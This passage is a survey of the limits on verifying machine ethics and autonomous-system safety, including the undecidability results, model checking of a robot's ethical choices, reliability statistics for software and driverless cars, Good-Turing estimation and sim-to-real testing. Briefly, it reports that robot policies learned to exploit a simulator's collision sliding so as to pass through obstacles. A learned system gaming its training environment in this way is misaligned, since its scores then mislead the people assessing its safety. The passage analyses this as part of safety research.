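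Graff also allows that people might reasonably use machines where rules cannot fully capture the right response. Driving calls for discretion, but a driverless car that sometimes makes the wrong moral decision could still be worth using if it prevents many deaths from human error. A safety engineer would reason the same way. On this view, a specification with exceptions may be good enough, depending on how often the exceptions arise and how much harm they do.

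### What no algorithm can decide

Some writers have looked for a mathematical proof that nobody can guarantee ethical behaviour in a machine. They usually start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly in every case.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result. It states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs (*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, 2026). A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its text reads, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. One example is giving an acceptable answer to every request.

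*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Applied to acceptable answers, it runs like this:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could read any program and say correctly whether it gives an acceptable answer to every request.
2. Take a program P and an input w, and suppose we want to know whether P ever stops on w. Take also a program G that is known to answer every request acceptably.
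3. Write a new program that, whatever the request, first runs P on w, discards the result, and then does what G would do.
4. If P stops on w, the new program gives the same acceptable answers as G. If P runs for ever, the new program never answers at all.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops on w. No algorithm can do that for every P and w, so the checker cannot exist.

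*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns the halting problem into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past installs software that controls a railway switch. She may have reformed, or she may have hidden an instruction that will one day send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot has her source code and should detain her only if the code is malicious. There is a right answer and the robot has all the information, but no algorithm can find the answer in every such case.

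Englert and colleagues proved that this remains true even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. The robot must still determine whether any input would trigger the harmful instruction. A program can take an input of length n, simulate another program for n steps, and trigger the instruction only if the other program stops within that time. Each run is short, but determining whether any input triggers the instruction requires determining whether the other program ever stops.

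In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) considers a military drone that has learned its moral principles from data. The drone is on course to strike an airbase when civilians gather nearby. It must reconsider, and it will carry on with the strike unless it reaches a new decision. Passamonti argues that, because of the halting problem, no checking machine can guarantee that the drone will finish deliberating, so it might kill the civilians without having decided to. Passamonti concludes that machines that learn their principles in this way cannot be moral agents, but leaves open whether the argument extends to machines with programmed rules.

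### What takes too long to compute

Even where an algorithm exists, it may be too slow to use. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, analyzed moral decisions using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the required computation grows with the size of the input. In one of the simplest cases, a machine evaluates actions by their consequences, using an imaginary oracle that instantly returns the moral value of any plan. To find the best single action among n, the machine queries the oracle n times.

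The work grows much faster if the machine can combine actions, because the value of a combination may not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Two medicines may each help a patient but be dangerous together. The order of the actions can also matter. The table gives the number of plans to compare if the machine can use each action at most once.

| Available actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
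|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

Real machines have no oracle, so they must estimate the consequences themselves. Stenseke surveys proofs that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient general method. Approximating them is also NP-hard. Some kinds of planning with incomplete information and no time limit are undecidable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow.

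Most of these results, however, are about finding the best action, whereas a safety engineer needs one that is good enough. Stenseke notes that small problems remain manageable, as the first row of the table shows, and that many hard problems become easier when they have structure to exploit. Stenseke also doubts that such an analysis can reveal much about a driverless car unless it starts from that particular car's capacities.

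Following a rule usually saves computation because it is faster than comparing plans. Stenseke warns that this saving can be misleading, because somebody had to work out the rule, and unless people keep comparing it with alternatives, they are trusting that what worked before will keep working.

### Proofs about a particular program

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs, and such a proof can cover every input the program accepts. For example, although no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" once will. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* therefore goes too far in suggesting that the guarantees of verification systems "can never be total".

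Programmers also have an advantage over the robot in the railway dilemma. The robot had to judge code that somebody else might have written to deceive it, whereas programmers can write their own code so that its properties are easy to prove. Englert and colleagues accept that their result concerns the worst case, and that such cases may be rare and artificial. They oppose autonomous weapons, but recommend requiring makers of intelligent machines in general to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.

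*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to design an AI system so that its properties can be proved. Designers can build it from components already proved sound, joined by operations that preserve the property they want. They can also make sure that it stops. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may not finish, but its designers can limit the number of calls.

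Designers could also give Passamonti's drone such a limit, so that it aborts the strike if it has not decided by the deadline. It would then no longer kill people merely because it was still calculating, though its decisions could still be bad.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before the system uses it. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes one that the judge approves. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, however badly the original network behaves, provided that the network and the judge always finish running.

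The guarantee depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. A taxi that must either block an ambulance by waiting or risk a collision by moving may have no acceptable output. Their filter is a more general version of the default response and, like the lift door, works only if a safe response is always available.

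### Verifying a robot's ethical choices

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) produced a proof about moral choice. They started with a consequence engine that Winfield and others had designed, which simulates a robot's possible actions and evaluates the results. They rewrote it as a small program that they could examine with a model checker, which is software that follows every possible execution of a program or model and reports any that violate a stated property.

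The scenario has a hole in the ground, a robot trying to reach a goal, and people who may walk into the hole. The robot can sometimes save a person by getting in the way. The choice and its verification have four steps:

1. **Labelling.** For each available action, a simulation reports any bad outcomes. The possible labels are that a human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision.
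2. **Scoring.** Each outcome has a number for its severity. In the original scheme, safety scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10.
3. **Ranking.** The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans. From those it keeps the ones with the lowest score for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.
4. **Checking.** The model checker goes through every combination of labels to see whether the engine ever breaks the intended order of priorities.

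Suppose the robot can either carry on and let a person fall into the hole, or block the person's path and collide with them. Harm to the person scores 10 if the robot carries on and 4 if it blocks them, so the engine selects blocking. If the robot could also protect the person by driving into the hole itself, harm to the person would score 0 and the engine would select that option, sacrificing the robot to prevent a minor collision. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express the view that severe damage to a robot is sometimes worse than slight harm to a person.

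In the fourth step, the researchers tested the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions and let each of the four labels apply or not apply to each action, which makes 16 yes-or-no features and 65,536 combinations. The model checker covered them all, so it could prove things that a sample of test runs could not, such as that the engine selects an action that drops a human into the hole only if every other action would do so too.

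The same study shows how little this guarantees about people's safety. Dennis and colleagues also placed the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares with two humans. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell into the hole if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that person. But they could not prove that the humans were always safe, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They calculated that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72 per cent.

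Neither person appeared to be in danger until they had taken a step, so the robot first moved to the far corner nearest its goal, where it could no longer reach the second human. This choice was correct given that the engine evaluated only one action ahead.

The proof also does not check whether the labels are correct. If the simulation predicts that a person will walk around the hole, but the person cannot see it, the engine receives the label "safe" and may drive past. The person can then fall even though every proved statement about the engine's choices remains true. The proof verifies those choices but does not validate the labels, scores and priorities, which may not suit the world in which the robot works. Even the 25 squares were a simplification, made because the model checker needs a finite number of states and could not have explored a real room.

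Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, propose separating evidence-gathering from ethical reasoning. Specialised components would gather evidence about matters such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" would reason from that evidence. Engineers could then verify the arbiter and check the accuracy of the evidence separately. Dennis and Fisher found that existing systems had mostly avoided the problem of gathering evidence by using very simple methods or having the facts supplied in advance. An early "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, for instance, was designed on the assumption that the weapon could identify its targets accurately.

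They add that programmers can make mistakes both in coding the rules and in stating them. A model checker can find coding mistakes, but it will find mistakes in the stated rules only if somebody has written down what the rules should achieve as a property to check. This becomes harder as the number of rules grows. Dennis and Fisher discuss a fairly simple care robot that used eight ethical features to choose among six actions, and its principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions.

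Miles Brundage's *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), which Stenseke cites as having reached similar conclusions less formally, argues that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Model checking helps with the computation when the choice is small enough. It cannot settle whose interests should come first when the people affected disagree, and a verified machine will carry out a bad order of priorities as faithfully as a good one. Model checking also cannot show how often the labels will be wrong in use, so engineers have to estimate that by running the machine and counting its failures.

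## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A test record with no failures is the easiest to interpret. Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of r failures an hour, and no failure makes another more or less likely. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If r is one failure per 1,000 hours, the machine has a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure and a 5 per cent chance of running for 3,000.

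To show that the failure rate is below r, testers use the formula to find how long a test must be for a machine with a rate of exactly r to have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without failing. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.05 gives rt = 3.0, so t is about 3/r hours. If a machine runs that long without failing, either its rate is below r or it got a result that had at most a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below r, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. The machine must run without failing for about 4.6/r hours to give 99 per cent confidence, and about 0.7/r hours to give 50 per cent.

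Two targets show how quickly the numbers grow:

- Civil airliners must have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures an hour. Showing this takes 3/10^−9, or 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for a single machine.
- Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a driverless car does no worse takes 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles without a death.

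The airliner target is reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to programs that control aircraft and reactors. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the start. But its inputs are unpredictable, so it fails at irregular times, and the exponential formula fits these failures well if the chance of failure per input stays constant.

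Two NASA researchers considered a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10^10 hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, they would have to test for about three times as long without seeing a failure.

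Programmers normally correct each fault that testing reveals, and statisticians can extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults would so rarely cause a failure.

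Engineers also hoped to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, a single version fails about every 12 days, but the three-version system fails about once in 93 million hours. Engineers could then claim extreme reliability after measuring only the modest reliability of each version.

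This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail in pairs about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century, probably see no joint failure, and estimate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. Where failures are common enough to count, the evidence is against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

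Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions written by teams that never communicate can still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If these failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000.

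Littlewood and Strigini also took a Bayesian approach, which treats the failure rate as uncertain and updates a prior belief about it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing, so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further million is about one in 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must be almost convinced before testing that the program is that reliable.

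Even if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the same reasoning gives the next project only an 11 in 12 chance of success. Correcting faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to be found and fixed first. In one military command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

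Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems that do not need such reliability from software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to supply any further reliability needed. Testers can support that figure by running about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two wrote that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in those tests depends on whether the simulation and the program judging its results are correct.

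### Three questions about driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to answer three questions. The report made the problem familiar outside software engineering. The years in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, and all the figures are for 95 per cent confidence.

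| Human rate per 100 million miles | Is the cars' rate at most this high, given a record with no failures? | What is the cars' rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about this high? | Is the cars' rate below this, if it is really 20 per cent lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
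| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

A test of 275 million miles is long enough only if no one dies during it, so many good cars would fail. A car as safe as a human driver has a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death, a car twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and a car ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance.

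The 8.8 billion miles is the distance needed to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The uncertainty in a count of x random events is roughly √x, so the 95 per cent margin, as a share of the count, is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20 per cent, x must be 96, and cars would travel 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died. A small fleet would need the 400 years to drive that far, and nobody would run such a test before putting the cars on sale.

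The 11 billion miles are for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. That distance gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 20 per cent improvement in safety, while 5 billion miles gives only a 50 per cent chance. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, the distance needed rises to 215 billion miles.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, and commercial fleets now have many more than 100 cars. But Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could demonstrate before release, and a developer with 100,000 cars on public roads would in effect have released them already.

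### Assumptions behind the calculation

The zero-failure bound applies to one unchanged system, and to tests that sample the conditions of use in their true proportions.

A software update violates the first assumption. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and an update then introduces a fault that will kill someone every 20 million miles. The earlier miles could not reveal the fault because the old software did not have it. If mileage is the only evidence, the count must restart at zero with each update. Developers update their cars to make them safer, and usually succeed, but the calculation does not account for that.

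A distribution shift breaks the second assumption even if the software stays the same. A car might have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on dry roads and 20 per 100 million in heavy rain. If one test mile in 100 is rainy, its overall rate in testing is about 1.2 per 100 million. In a city where one mile in five is rainy, the same car has a rate of 4.8. Testers can also cause a shift by choosing easy roads. A critic on the website Driverless Future noted that motorways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had about 12 per cent of fatal crashes.

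Many developers rely on scenario-based testing, which concentrates on situations they consider dangerous. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain that such tests can reveal faults that would take years to appear on ordinary roads. But passing 10,000 of them does not establish a car's failure rate unless somebody also knows how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Correcting the faults may not make the car much safer either, if they would have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years.

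The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial. But the thousands of dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed during the San Francisco power cut were not independent tests, because one event had caused them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test results depend on one another. For some systems, more failure-free tests eventually lower the confidence that the assessor can justify. A long run of successes may then be better evidence that the tests are alike than that the software is good. Confidence does not fall in this way for a system simple enough that it may have no faults at all, such as some reactor protection systems.

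In the exchange with Jones, Strigini accepted that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong for cars. He defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions will also fail under realistic ones.

### Counting earlier evidence

Strigini's main criticism of the RAND calculation is that it ignores all evidence except miles driven. Developers take precautions when they build a driverless car, and these give some reason to expect it to be safe before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, proposes a cautious way to take such reasons into account. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so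 much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then find the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them.

Suppose the assessors are 90 per cent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the car is very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that it is at least as safe as a human driver are then 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Each failure-free mile raises these odds slightly, and 69 million miles are enough. If the assessors start with only 10 per cent confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million failure-free miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

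The benefit is smaller than it may seem, because the assessors in the favourable case already thought it 90 per cent likely, before testing, that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. They might base this on simulations, the record of similar systems, or proofs about a simple backup system that stops the car, but somebody has to show that such evidence justifies that much confidence. Without further prior evidence, no number of failure-free miles would justify a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer.

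Deaths during testing also greatly increase the number of miles the cautious method requires. After 43 deaths, it would take about 79 billion miles to show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

The same approach gives partial credit for experience gained with an older version or in another city. Take a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, and suppose its maker wants to show that it is as safe as a human driver in city B:

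- If the assessors are certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, it needs no further miles.
- If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more.
- If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million more.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that were enough in city A because the assessors there had strong prior confidence in the car itself. In city B they have only a comparison with A, and they doubt it. The same figures apply to a new software version that the assessors expect to be no worse than the old one, so a one-in-five chance that an update has made the car worse is enough to make most of the car's earlier record useless for this purpose.

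*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a change of season. In its example, assessors are 90 per cent confident that a car is no more likely to fail in a summer driving scenario than in a winter one. The 1,000 winter scenarios completed without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones.

Prior evidence can also help an operator decide how fast to expand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Peter Bishop and colleagues to start with a small deployment and use each period of safe operation to justify the next stage. The operator has to show in advance only that the next stage will probably be safe, not that the whole fleet will be safe for its whole life. The drawback is that the testing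 involves other road users.

### Learning from milder failures

The table of miles shows that a test based on reported crashes needs far less driving than one based on deaths. Reported crashes are about 170 times as frequent, so a few million miles can show whether a fleet crashes less than human drivers do. The critic on Driverless Future said that ignoring this was the largest flaw in the statistical argument. Rates of minor, injury and fatal crashes are correlated, and it is hard to see why a car that is much better than people at avoiding small crashes would be much worse at avoiding fatal ones.

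The critic conceded that the correlation will differ between driverless cars and people, and whether the short cut works depends on how much. If a driverless car has half as many crashes as a human driver, but each is three times as likely to kill, it will cause 50 per cent more deaths. That could happen with a car that handles slow traffic perfectly but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway. Crash counts are therefore evidence about deaths only when somebody has also examined how severe the crashes are.

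Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the software, are more frequent still, and California has required companies to report them. Zhao and colleagues consider them a poor measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and dangerous moments that end well by luck may go unnoticed. As the software improves, drivers also come to trust it and watch less carefully, which can itself lower the count. A company that wants good figures can tell its drivers to intervene less. A count that has fallen for several years is also weak evidence about the latest update, which may have reversed the trend.

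Even a complete list of failures can mislead if it omits the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that assessors whose logs record only that the monitor failed may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data cautiously.

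A separate objection to the RAND report's statistics has little force against the figures above. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, pointed out that the bell-shaped curve is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using an exact method, Young calculated that cars in California, the United States and China would need to drive only millions of miles, though cars in Sweden, where fatal crashes are rarer, would need 1.9 billion. Kalra and Paddock did not use the curve for the 275 million miles, and they used it for the larger distances only where they expected more than 30 deaths, when it works well. Young was also asking whether the cars' fatal crash rate is below the human rate after zero to ten fatal crashes, which takes fewer miles than detecting a 20 per cent improvement.

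### Estimating how often something new will happen

A failure rate doesn't show how much of the world the tests have covered. A car may have a clean record because it can handle every situation, or because it hasn't yet met the ones it would handle badly. To estimate how often new situations will still come up, testers can use a method that, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while trying to break the German Enigma cipher.

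The Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, which statisticians call the missing mass. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

To see why it works, we can remove each observation from the record in turn and check whether it would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. It would have been new only if its kind occurs once in the record. The share of observations that would have been new is therefore the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of observations.

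Suppose a fleet has recorded a million encounters with other road users and obstacles, and 200 kinds of encounter occurred exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. At 50,000 encounters a day, the fleet will meet about ten new kinds daily.

Like the zero-failure bound, the estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same source as past ones, so it does not cover a move to another country. It also depends on how people sort the encounters. An escaped ostrich is a new kind of encounter if each species counts separately, but not if all animals on the road count as one kind. The method estimates the combined chance of all unseen kinds, not the chance of any particular one.

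*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds of events that have occurred, but too rarely for a machine-learning system to handle them reliably. A system that has met something twice may be hardly better prepared than one that has never met it. Statisticians have long made estimates about unseen events, but the paper notes that they had seldom explicitly connected these estimates with the risks of deploying machine-learning systems.

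Most importantly, the estimate doesn't measure harm. The Good-Turing figure for the fleet that meets ten new situations a day is the same whether one in a million of those situations leads to a serious injury or one in 1,000 does. The first rate means about one serious injury every 270 years, and the second means about one every 100 days.

The record contains some evidence on this point, because each of those 200 single encounters was of a kind the car had not met before. If it handled all of them safely, the zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent confidence that it would do harm in fewer than 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, of first encounters with other kinds, provided those kinds are no harder than the 200. At ten such encounters a day, that still allows about one harmful encounter a week. By the same calculation, a machine ethicist who believes that moral judgement would help in unforeseen situations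 would need thousands of first encounters to show that it does.

### Heavy tails

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, has argued that finding and fixing faults on the road may never make cars safe enough. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

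| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| After a billion test miles | The car has met each kind about ten times | The car has met about 1 per cent of the kinds |
| Distance between surprises once engineers have fixed every kind seen | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

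The makers see about 1,000 surprises in either world and may work equally hard to fix them. In the second world, fixing them prevents almost no future surprises, because nearly every one is of a kind that will not come back for a very long time. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that events that are individually very rare make up a large part of the total.

The makers could not tell from failure counts alone which world they are in, but they could tell from the Good-Turing estimate. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind will have occurred exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance is about 99 per cent. Koopman put a question mark on his suggestion that the real world has a heavy tail, and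 companies that keep detailed logs could check it. Most real roads probably lie between the two extremes, with some surprises that recur often enough to be worth fixing and others that do not.

In Koopman's worlds, every surprise also matters equally. A heavy tail of harmless oddities, such as people in unusual costumes whom the car still treats correctly as people, would not matter much. One general ability can also handle many kinds of surprise, as when a lift door reopens for anything in its way. A correction that improves such an ability fixes far more cases than the one that prompted it.

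Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that cars must be robust when they meet something new, and must be able to detect that it is new. Koopman later called remote assistance "the unlikely hero" in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, but wanted the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. Remote helpers can deal with ten new situations a day if they arrive one at a time, but may be overwhelmed if one event surprises much of the fleet at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

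## Whether simulators and test tracks predict behaviour in the physical world

A developer who cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before release can simulate many of them. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and testers can repeat a dangerous moment as often as they like. But the results are evidence about real roads only if the simulator responds as the world would and the testers include the right situations.

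### Scenario-based testing

Developers usually build simulated tests from scenarios, which are short episodes of traffic such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list scenarios, using crash reports, recordings of traffic and hazard analysis.
2. They describe each scenario with parameters, such as the gap between the cars, their speeds and the grip of the road, and set a range for each.
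3. A computer runs the scenario with many combinations of values and records any crashes and near misses.
4. Staff repeat a few of the runs with a real car on a closed track, often with dummies in place of people, and check that the car behaves as it did in the simulation.

Testing every combination of ten values for each of four parameters takes 10,000 runs, and with eight parameters it takes 100 million. Testers therefore sample the combinations or use software that searches for the worst ones. Such a search can find a dangerous combination of speed, gap and wet road that no engineer had imagined, but it can vary only what someone has made a parameter.

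In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman said that a common computer vision system his team had worked with failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video with a little visual noise. Testers who varied the pedestrians' speed, height and direction but not their clothing would have missed the fault. They would have had no reason to suspect it, since people wear such clothing to be seen.

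A test track has real tyres, light and sensors, so it can reveal errors in the simulator's physics. But its runs come from the same list of scenarios as the simulator's, so they cannot reveal what the list omits. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, compare the car industry's effort to collect every possible driving scenario to building a "digital rail". They object that nobody knows how to tell when the collection is large enough. The Good-Turing estimate partly addresses this by estimating how often new kinds of situation still turn up, but only in the places where the collectors have driven.

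### The same robot in a simulator and in a room

Fatal crashes are so rare that it is hard to check a driving simulator against them. Simulators for small robots are easier to check, because researchers can run the same policy (the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) hundreds of times in a simulator and in a physical room, then compare the success rates. They usually summarise the comparison with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they show no linear trend.

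*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), an early study, compared robot navigation in a real room and a simulated replica. The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres and had cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. The researchers scanned it to make the replica in Habitat, a simulator used for a public navigation competition in 2019. Nine policies steered a small wheeled robot from point to point, with 405 runs each in the room and the replica. With the competition's settings, almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in the replica, but success rates in the room varied widely, and the correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.18.

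Much of the gap came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched anything. Some policies had learned shortcuts in simulation that in effect passed through obstacles. Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off, tried several levels of random error in the robot's movements, and raised the correlation to 0.844.

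That figure is probably too high, because they chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies and did not test those settings on others. With only nine policies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. On another measure, which also rewarded short routes, the adjusted simulator still put 5 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

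Sliding was meant to make simulators and video games smoother for human players, but the policies learned to exploit it during training. A system that learns inside a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's errors, so a high score there may partly reflect how well it has learned them.

Researchers have since made similar comparisons for robot arms that follow written instructions. *PolaRiS* (2025) describes using short videos to build simulated copies of six real scenes, then comparing four policies in them. The simulated scores agreed well with real ones only after the researchers briefly trained each policy on simulated examples, so the version tested in the simulator differed slightly from the released one. On LIBERO, an older benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although their performance on physical robots ranged from poor to good.

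In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up an object with the results of 752 real attempts and found a correlation of 0.96. They had fewer real attempts at opening and closing things such as drawers, where the correlations were positive but less certain.

### Learned world models

Developers can train a neural network on video and use it as the simulator instead of programming the physics. This network, a kind of world model, takes the current camera image and the robot's intended movement and generates the next image. The policy uses that image to choose the next movement, the network generates another image, and at the end a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Developers do not have to build each object by hand, which saves a lot of work when the objects include cloth, liquids or people.

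Two of the most impressive results come from comparisons with RoboArena, which tests policies on physical robots at several institutions. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a world model's scores with RoboArena's published leaderboard, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predicted and real results for policies from the same leaderboard. The table lists them alongside the studies that used conventional simulators.

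| Study | Simulator | Policies | Real trials | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | Scan of a laboratory room | 9 | 405 | 0.18, then 0.844 after adjustment |
| *PolaRiS* | Scenes rebuilt from video | 4 | 20 per policy in each of 6 scenes | At least 0.81 in every scene |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Learned world model | 6 | 540 | 0.983 |
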